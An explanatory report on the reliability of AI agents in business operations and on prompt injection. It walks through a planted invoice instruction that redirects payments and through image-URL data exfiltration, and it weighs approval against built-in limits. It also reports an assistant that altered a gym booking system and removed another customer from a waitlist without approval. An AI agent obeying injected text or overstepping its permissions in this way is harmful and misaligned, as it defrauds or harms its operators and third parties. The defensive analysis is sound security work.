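# Can AI agents run business operations without human supervision? The evidence on reliability and prompt injection

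## How agents do operational work, and how outside text can redirect them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Businesses have begun to give agents recurring operational work such as purchasing, payments, customer service, scheduling and record keeping. Some of this work is unsupervised, meaning no person approves or checks the agent's actions before they take effect.

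An agent can make a mistake, or an outsider can steer it by planting instructions in an email, document or web page that it reads. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. A company deciding whether its agents can work alone has to consider both problems, because an agent that rarely misreads an invoice may still follow instructions planted in one.

### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that an ordinary program can run in response to the model's output, such as searching a mailbox, looking up an order or scheduling a transfer. The model produces only text, and the program around it turns some of that text into action.

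*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works. Agents for office work follow the same pattern. The program assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

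In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything the agent read at its second step is still there at its ninth, unless the program has condensed the history to save space. The company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all end up in the same prompt.

### One invoice, two ways to go wrong

Suppose a wholesaler gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers on time. An invoice for £1,240 arrives from a firm that makes cartons. The agent might proceed like this:

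1. It lists the unread mail and opens the message from the carton firm.
2. It extracts the text of the attached PDF: supplier, invoice number, items, total.
3. It searches the purchase orders and finds one for 400 cartons at £3.10 each.
4. It compares the invoice with the order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived, a check that accountants call three-way matching.
5. It looks up the carton firm's bank account in the company's records and schedules a transfer for the due date.
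6. It marks the email as handled and opens the next one.

The model chose each step in that sequence after reading the result of the last. This distinguishes an agent from older office automation, which follows steps someone wrote in advance.

Products on sale automate different parts of this work. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent in its Business Central accounting software moves through the screens as an employee would, choosing buttons and filling in fields by context. It monitors a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says the agent posts nothing to the accounts without a person's explicit approval. The overview says the agent lacks order matching, though Microsoft planned a public preview of that feature for January 2026.

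Coupa, which sells purchasing software, reports in *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI* that its agent assembled 14 payment batches in its first five weeks of production, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A person or a separate system still has to release each batch, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. The finance company Ramp has announced agents for coding invoices, approving them and processing the payments (Bramwell, 2025, *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*).

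The wholesaler's agent could also make an ordinary error, such as misreading £1,240 as £7,240 at step 2 because the scan is poor. Step 4 should catch this, because the total won't match the purchase order. But an electricity bill has no purchase order, so a misread total there could go straight through to the bank. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists related errors: an agent may call a real tool with the wrong values, or misreport what a tool returned, and later steps then build on the error. Such mistakes are annoying and sometimes expensive, but nobody intends them, and a known supplier would probably return the £6,000 overpayment.

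Now suppose the invoice is correct and the order is real, but whoever sent the PDF has added a passage meant for the software that will process it, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice. In it, the sender claims that the carton firm has changed banks and tells the agent to replace the account on record before paying. Step 2 copies the passage into the prompt along with everything else. If the model acts on it, the agent pays the right amount for a genuine order into a stranger's account. Three-way matching doesn't catch this because it compares goods, quantities and prices, which all agree.

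Injected instructions exploit the broad mandate that makes an agent useful. An accounts-payable agent, for example, has more or less the task of going through email and doing whatever seems necessary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against giving an agent such a loose instruction, because it makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

An error rate is also less informative about attacks than about ordinary mistakes, because it is an average over the invoices that happen to arrive. An attacker can try one wording after another until something works, then send it to every company that uses the same product.

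### One stream of text

A clerk who came across the odd passage might fall for it too, but would at least know which words came from the supplier. The model cannot make that distinction as reliably. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model responds to a prompt only by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. The model has no internal separation between instructions and data.

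The security writer Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection with a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so someone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the typed text as data so the database cannot execute it.

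NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes prompt injection as similar to SQL injection. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely.

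Developers label the parts of a prompt to show the model how much weight each should have. In Codex, every item carries a role, and the system's instructions rank above the user's. AI companies train their models to respect such rankings. The labels help, but a model can still disregard them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) shares the common view among security researchers that delimiters, role labels and written warnings "do not create a hard security boundary".

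In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how little a label may matter inside the model. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whose words the model takes a passage to be. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes would pick up only the labels. Then they ran a conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The probes gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, both under its proper label and after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words.

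Style therefore outweighed the label, and an outsider can control the style. In 1,000 attempted data thefts by injection, attacks succeeded more often the more thoroughly the model had misidentified the source of the text. The probes need access to a model's internals, so it is unclear whether the closed models that most companies rent are equally vulnerable. But all of these models read instructions and outside text as a single stream, so anyone who wants a boundary that holds every time has to build it in the software around the model.

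### Direct injection, indirect injection and plain lies

NIST sorts these attacks by who carries them out. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user, such as a customer who types instructions into a shop's refund chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early paper on indirect injection.

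The carton invoice is an example of this. The attacker needs only an address for invoices, not a login to any of the wholesaler's systems. Security people use the term "untrusted input" for any content the agent reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written. That includes most of an accounts department's inbox, but untrusted input also turns up in less obvious places. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The security firm Blue41 reports influencing a bank's AI assistant through the description field of a transfer, which anyone who can send the victim money can fill in. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, describe the EchoLeak case, in which a single email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak files.

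A forged invoice can mislead an agent without containing any instruction to it. For example, someone might copy a real firm's letterhead and bill the wholesaler for goods that nobody ordered. If the agent pays, it has done what its owner asked, but on false facts, so better separation of instructions from data would not help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that false data can corrupt the values an agent passes to its tools, such as an account number, even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

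The two are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Every invoice is a request for money, and a notice of new bank details is partly information and partly an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) finds that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than simple commands, and compares detecting them to detecting a lie. The wholesaler can catch many forgeries by checking the invoice against its own records, but this check stops an injection only if the injected text can't get the agent to skip it or alter the records first.

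### Who looks, and when

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the ways people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight of an agent takes four forms, which differ mainly in timing.

Approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse a proposed action before it happens. Microsoft requires it before the Payables Agent creates a supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice, and OpenAI often has its agents ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. The size of what is approved matters, because one approval can cover many invoices that the approver never opened. Coupa's batches averaged about 170 payments and $1.4 million.

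In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. Microsoft lets users halt a task at any point. Monitoring works only if someone is looking at the right moment and can keep up, but agents often produce steps faster than people can read them.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards relies on a record, such as the Payables Agent's timeline of every step. A reviewer can correct a wrong ledger entry, but can do very little if the agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger. The record can still help detect attackers early, because David C expects most of them to need several attempts, which may show up as a run of failed tool calls.

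Sampling means checking only a share of the agent's actions, perhaps one in twenty. Ordinary errors recur, so a sample can estimate how often they happen. Sampling is poor at catching manipulation, because a random check of that size would miss a single invoice containing injected instructions 19 times out of 20.

All four depend on a person noticing something. A built-in limit does not, because software outside the model enforces it whatever the model decides. An agent with no tool for bank transfers cannot make one, even if the text of the PDF leads it to try. Such limits are easy to confuse with instructions, which the model may not follow. Codex's prompt, for example, describes its sandbox, the closed-off area in which its commands run, but the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions. Bolin notes that it confines only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers need their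 own guards. Similarly, the wholesaler's instructions can forbid payments to new accounts, but the model could still make one unless the payment system rejects new accounts.

A company can combine a limit on what an agent can do with a requirement for human approval. When the Payables Agent creates a new supplier, the accounting software blocks all processing for that supplier until a person lifts the block. Microsoft says this usually happens after a phone call to the supplier's finance department. The agent cannot lift the block itself. If the wholesaler had put the same hold on changes to an existing supplier's bank account, the passage in the carton invoice would have led to a blocked record and a phone call.

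Few people would want to approve every routine action, though. A bookkeeper can undo a draft entry in a minute, whereas consequential actions, such as making a payment, deleting data or sending a file outside the company, are costly or hard to reverse. People disagree about which actions, if any, need a person's decision. UT Austin teaches students to make an agent ask before any irreversible step that has effects outside its sandbox, and to let it do reversible work freely inside the sandbox. PYMNTS describes a possible arrangement in which people handle only exceptions, such as a first-time payee or a sudden change in a supplier's bank details. Others would let the agent run and accept some losses, as firms already do with staff. Still others would limit what the agent can do so that manipulating it could cause little harm.

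## The case for letting agents act without approval

Companies use agents to save staff time, but a person who has to approve each step saves little. Most people who object to approval start with this point, then add that most of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo, that employees also make mistakes and fall for tricks, and that models are improving quickly.

Few proponents of letting agents act without approval would remove people altogether. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of shops, comes closest. Amazon would keep approval for the few actions that need it.

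### What approval costs

Suppose the wholesaler receives 600 invoices a month and a clerk spends five minutes on each, or 50 hours in all. The agent takes six steps per invoice, so approving every step means 3,600 approvals a month. At ten seconds each, they take ten hours, but ten seconds is only long enough for the clerk to see that a request looks normal. To confirm that the total is right, the clerk has to open the PDF, find the purchase order and check what the warehouse received, which is most of the original job. If this takes four minutes per invoice, the approvals take 40 hours and the agent saves only ten.

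Requiring approval also slows the work down. An agent can deal with Saturday's email the same day, but a step that needs approval has to wait until someone is available to give it, and so do all the later steps.

People may respond to slow approval by avoiding it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations about their use of AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), some of those organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stopped asking for permission when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. Those reviews covered whole projects, so they are only indirect evidence about approving an agent's individual actions, but a clerk with 3,600 requests to click through has a similar reason to try to avoid them.

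Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, also doubts that repeated approvals are worth much. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he said that people who approve agents' actions time after time start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after enough false ones. He would still use approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", but not at high speed.

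Amazon's alternative is to make someone responsible for an agent without requiring that person to approve each step. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, each agent has its own identity, the logs record which employee it acted for, and whoever deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker calls this keeping people "on the loop", meaning that managers decide what an agent may do before it starts work.

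### A worker who will sometimes be fooled

Employers already let people act alone in jobs where strangers lie to them. OpenAI's March 2026 post about resisting prompt injection uses the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The company has to trust the worker to issue them for the right reasons, even though some customers might falsely claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm unless the worker pays.

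The worker has rules to follow, but the company expects some customers to succeed anyway. To limit the damage, it uses other software to cap what a customer can receive and to flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking "what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation" and giving the AI agent the same ones. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that he expects many jobs to need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

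With a cap in place, a company can work out whether approval is worth paying for. Approval saves money only if the review costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the chance of a bad action, times the loss it causes, times the share of bad actions the reviewer catches. Say an agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, none above £30, and 1% of them are wrong. The company loses at most £600. A supervisor on £20 an hour who spends two minutes on each refund costs about £1,330, so the review loses money even if the supervisor catches every mistake. Approval is worth paying for on a £50,000 payment, since a 0.1% chance of losing it justifies spending up to £50 on a check.

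OpenAI also expects that a "maximally intelligent" model will eventually "resist social engineering better than a human agent", but adds that this is "not always feasible or cost-effective depending on the application". A company handling thousands of small requests may well choose a cheaper model, which the prediction doesn't cover.

OpenAI compares the agent to an employee, but it still relies on a person's decision for some of the riskiest actions and does not claim that companies can drop approval today. It says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. ChatGPT's sandboxed apps also ask for consent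 when the software detects unexpected communication.

AWS advises companies to start with human approval and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire", according to Help Net Security.

### What agents do at present

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how risky agents' actions are. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. Claude read the calls in context and estimated how much harm a mistake could do, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved.

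About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's own programmers also stepped in less over time. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

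Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive promote a similar idea. All three companies sell AI and gain when customers hand over more work. Anthropic still wants people to be able to monitor an agent and intervene, but it opposes rules that would make them approve every action, because those rules would add "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

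The study supports unsupervised business operations less strongly than its percentages appear to. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, while finance, customer service and sales each made up no more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code before they release it, but checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The figures for human involvement could be wrong in either direction. Researchers found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. But a customer might also review an agent's output later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The researchers also couldn't reliably separate real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations.

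The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, and Anthropic couldn't link the calls from its API into whole tasks. An agent that looks up 124 records and then makes one irreversible payment would produce that percentage, even though every task it finished would move money. The study also didn't measure how often actions caused harm. Most of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, so the data can't show what would happen if companies removed it.

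A low share of irreversible actions also makes it less work to approve just those actions. If only one call in 125 is irreversible, a person could check that one and let the agent make the other 124 without approval. The figure supports limiting approval to irreversible actions, not removing it altogether.

### Andon Labs' reasons for removing the manager

Andon Labs goes further than the large companies. It leased a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of the business and its two human employees. It gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. "Our vision is to automate everything", co-founder Lukas Petersson said, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). He thinks that if some part of the business doesn't work, the failure will show how far away full automation is.

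The founders' main reason is that they expect businesses like this to appear whatever they do. They would rather run them first, monitor every interaction and measure "how much autonomy an A.I. can responsibly hold". Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a similar aim, to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Petersson told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that he also wants the public to think about AI managers while people can still influence what happens.

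Andon Labs, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, has little faith in human approval. "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", according to its profile on Y Combinator's website. It works instead on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model misbehaves. By 2027, according to a recruiting notice on Y Combinator, such safety protocols will be the only software that companies need around a model.

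Petersson also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that established companies should fear competitors with almost no human staff. He said of the vending machine his company started with, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He estimated that AI could replace people in a business like Walmart within two years and in health care within five. But he admitted that agents do best in simple operations and struggle when they receive many requests at once.

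These reasons support running experiments more than they support an ordinary wholesaler copying them. Andon Labs pays its shop workers itself and guarantees their wages, so a bad decision by Luna doesn't cost them their income. It also studies the agent's records closely, which a company trying to save labour might not do.

Petersson's advice to large companies is less drastic. He suggests letting an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one, to see where the AI fails. This would be a cheap way to find ordinary errors, provided the copy could not pay anyone. It would reveal less about manipulation, because few attackers would have a reason to write messages for it yet.

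### When an attacker chooses the input

The refund desk calculation used a 1% error rate. As with the wholesaler's invoices, that rate is a fair basis for a budget only while nobody is writing inputs to make the agent fail. The agent might mishandle 1% of ordinary requests and still obey half of an attacker's messages.

OpenAI's post describes an attack of about that strength. In 2025, outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a routine follow-up about restructuring but contained instructions for the user's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked 50% of the time. If each attempt were independent, at least one of five such emails would succeed 97% of the time. Even an attack with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding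 at least once in 300 attempts, unless someone noticed and blocked the sender.

Attackers also choose their targets. Most of the wholesaler's mistakes involve ordinary sums, but someone who can steer the agent will aim for the largest payment it can make or the most valuable file it can send. A low average rate of harm in normal use therefore doesn't limit how much harm an attack could do, and neither does a successful probation period if nobody seriously tried to deceive the agent during it.

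Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that clerks face the same fraudsters, and that companies don't make a supervisor approve every refund. But a message that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others, whereas a second clerk may not believe a lie that fooled the first. Brandwine also points out that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to prison. Even if OpenAI's prediction comes true, a model that resists deception better than a person could still fail often enough to reward an attacker who can send thousands of messages at almost no cost.

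The stronger reply is to limit the total loss. A cap of £30 per customer isn't enough, because someone with 1,000 false accounts could still take £30,000. If the payment system also stops all refunds after £1,000 in a day, the company knows the most it can lose through refunds that day, however badly the agent behaves. Some losses, such as a leaked customer list, are hard to cap this way.

To justify letting an agent do a job without approval, a company would need to know the most damage an attacker could do through the actions the agent can take alone, repeated as often as the software allows. It would have to be able to bear that loss and discover it soon enough to prevent more. It would also need the agent's error rates on the same kind of work, a comparison with the employees who would otherwise do it, and some evidence that a reviewer would cost more than the losses they would prevent.

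Small refunds with a firm daily limit could plausibly meet those conditions now. Letting an agent change a supplier's bank details without approval would be much harder to justify, because one successful deception could redirect every later payment until somebody noticed.

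## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Defenders of human approval build their case on actions like a change to a supplier's bank details. They want a person to decide before the agent acts, for five reasons:

1. Agents still make mistakes that are hard to predict.
2. Outsiders can write to them.
3. Some of their actions are impossible to undo.
4. A person can check facts that the agent's text doesn't contain.
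5. Someone has to answer for the result.

### What the argument depends on

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes what happened when a user asked an AI assistant to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant couldn't put the other customer back. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does suggest that a company would struggle to list and forbid every possible mistake in advance.

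A person needs to approve consequential actions in advance because the company can't always undo the harm from mistakes like this or from planted instructions. For example, a bank may be unable to recover a transfer once a thief has moved the money.

The person approving an action also needs an independent source to check it against. Suppose the agent asks a clerk to approve new bank details for the carton firm, explaining that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk who reads only this will probably agree, even though the explanation comes from the forged passage. Calling the firm on a number from last year's contract would give the clerk information the attacker doesn't control. Approval without such a check adds very little protection. Software might eventually make some of these checks too, so a person's advantage may not last.

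All of these reasons are empirical, and better technology could weaken them. If an agent never made mistakes and no outsider could steer it, its payments would be correct, so it would hardly matter that they couldn't be reversed.

Even if an agent were perfectly reliable, a company would still have to settle who has the authority to commit its money and who must explain the decision to a supplier, an auditor or a court. For instance, whether to pay or fight a disputed bill depends on what the company wants, and its owner may reasonably want a person to decide, however good the agent is.

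### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) sets out a detailed official version of the argument. Six cyber-security agencies, including the British centre where David C works, wrote it. They come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May.

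The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. In their example, a phishing email contains instructions that cause an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware. They recommend filters for malicious instructions and a clear ranking of the instructions in the prompt, but expect input controls to reduce the risk only partially.

They also call for strict "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. In one hypothetical case, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

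The agencies ask for human approval only when an action has a high impact or a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed them.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the carton case, an agent that could classify its own actions might accept the forger's claim that the new account number merely corrects a typing error, and so not seek approval for the change.

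The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Having several agents check an action takes little effort and might catch a misread total, but an injected instruction could mislead all of them.

The agencies are stricter than many defenders of approval in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before giving it to an agent. Read strictly, this advice would keep agents away from supplier payments. Approval would then serve mainly to stop an agent with a harmless task from taking on a riskier one.

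The agencies support all of this advice with hypothetical scenarios, and they give no figures for how many bad actions human reviewers stop.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The best-known case on liability involved a chatbot that could only answer questions. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, posted elsewhere on the site, allowed no claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

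In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

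The decision doesn't bind other courts, and an agent might have issued the refund itself instead of just describing it. Still, its reasoning seems to apply fairly easily to agents, and a company that uses software to deal with customers will have trouble blaming the software for what it does.

The Air Canada case doesn't require companies to review anything, though. The airline would presumably have owed the same money if an employee had approved the wrong answer. Liability gives companies a financial reason to check expensive commitments, but not necessarily ones as small as C$650.

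Regulators have since begun to address AI agents that take actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) expects organisations that deploy agents to ensure that humans remain accountable. It cautions that an agent's autonomy may make responsibility harder to assign, because the usual way of assigning it assumes a fixed workflow.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents plan a payment, look up the details and carry it out. The payment is wrong, and the logs are too fragmented to show which agent or design decision caused the error. CISA lists such "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents.

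Approval helps assign responsibility because it leaves a record of who agreed to what. But a company can assign responsibility without it, as Amazon does. And a clerk who clicks through hundreds of requests a day may be blamed for decisions she never really made. Responsibility is a good reason for approval only where the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

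Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context.

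That is much weaker than requiring approval of each action. The article requires advance confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must verify the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A stop button would not help once a payments agent had sent a transfer.

Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act concentrates on providers, it doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

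Most back-office agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes hiring, evaluating workers and scoring individuals' credit, but not paying invoices, issuing refunds or keeping accounts.

A system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The EU narrowed this criterion in July 2026 with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a system intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

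The wholesaler's agent could still come under the Act if it were asked to filter job applications as well as invoices, because hiring work is on the list. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, some listed uses are not classed as high-risk because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026.

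The requirement does not apply yet, even to hiring. After the Omnibus, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. The AI Act does not currently require a European company to have a person approve its supplier payments.

### Approving a short list of actions

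Most defenders of human approval now concede that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and officials accepted that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them. Their work had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Instead, they proposed that people make decisions at set points, which a company would choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For other actions, people could monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. An agent that proved reliable would get more freedom.

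Singapore's framework for agents similarly calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether the oversight still works, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Unusual behaviour by the agent or limits set by the user can also trigger a request for approval.

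Reversibility alone doesn't give the wholesaler a short list. Each of its 600 monthly invoices ends in a payment, so approving every irreversible action would still mean 600 approvals. The company has to sort its payments by risk as well. Its rules might look like this:

| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or draft a ledger entry | The agent; a bookkeeper samples the results | Mistakes are easy to correct |
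| Pay a matched invoice under £5,000 to an account that a person has confirmed | The agent | The loss is limited and the recipient is known |
| Pay £5,000 or more, or pay without a matching order | A clerk, who opens the invoice and asks whoever ordered the goods | A mistake could be expensive |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | A clerk, who obtains a phone number independently of the request | One deception could redirect every later payment |
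| Delete records or send the ledger outside the company | A manager | The damage may be permanent |

Suppose these rules produce 40 requests a month and each takes 15 minutes. The clerk would spend ten hours on them, compared with 40 hours checking all 600 invoices, so the agent now saves 40 of the clerk's original 50 hours. The misread electricity bill would go to the clerk, because it has no purchase order. So would the carton firm's new bank details, and the phone call would expose the forgery.

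The list of actions that need human approval is short because one approval can cover many later actions. Once a person has confirmed the carton firm's account, the agent can make routine payments to it without asking again. But this works only if the payment software enforces the requirement for confirmation.

Actions that look harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Drafting a purchase order is easy to reverse, so it might not be on the list of actions that need approval. But if the agent can create orders, an attacker could get it to create one that matches a false invoice from an existing supplier, and the payment would go through as routine. The company would need to keep ordering and paying separate, or add new orders to the list.

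Messages that commit the company also belong on the list of actions that need approval, although recognising them may take some judgement. Air Canada's chatbot moved no money and deleted nothing, so its answer would not have needed approval under a list based on those actions. The wholesaler's agent could similarly accept a supplier's price rise by email.

A much larger business may need a lot of staff to review even a short list of actions. If a marketplace makes 100,000 payments a day and refers 1% of them to people, those people must make 1,000 decisions a day. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days. Giving them less time would make the careless approvals that Brandwine described more likely.

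Letting an agent earn more freedom also needs some care, because a clean record may only mean that nobody has tried to deceive it. After a good year, the wholesaler could reasonably raise its £5,000 limit and still require the phone call.

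## The case for limiting what an agent can do, and how far the limits hold

The phone call to the carton firm protects the wholesaler only if the clerk makes it, and some security researchers would rather not depend on that. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and that a busy person will sometimes approve the result, so they use built-in limits to try to keep the damage from a successful attack small.

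Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued since 2023 for limiting what an agent can do. He distrusts filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep looking for the other 5%. He also expects people to click "OK" on approval requests as fast as they can.

### Capabilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the agent fetches the data and sends it out. Even displaying an image from the web can leak data, because the agent can write the stolen data into the image's address, and whoever runs that website receives it.

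Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including Slack, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leak.

The wholesaler's agent has all three capabilities. It can see every supplier's prices, it reads invoices from strangers and it sends email. Its ability to send information out is probably the easiest to restrict. The mail software could limit the agent to sending standard payment notices to addresses already on file, and block it from opening web links. But the agent could then no longer answer a supplier's question in its own words or download an invoice from a link.

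None of this would stop the forged passage in the carton invoice, though. That forger wants money, not data, and an agent without email could still change an account number and send money to it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers payments as well. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

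- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes making a payment or editing a record. If a job needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Paying invoices needs all three, so the wholesaler would have to give one up:

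| Property removed | How the wholesaler could do it | Work the agent could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
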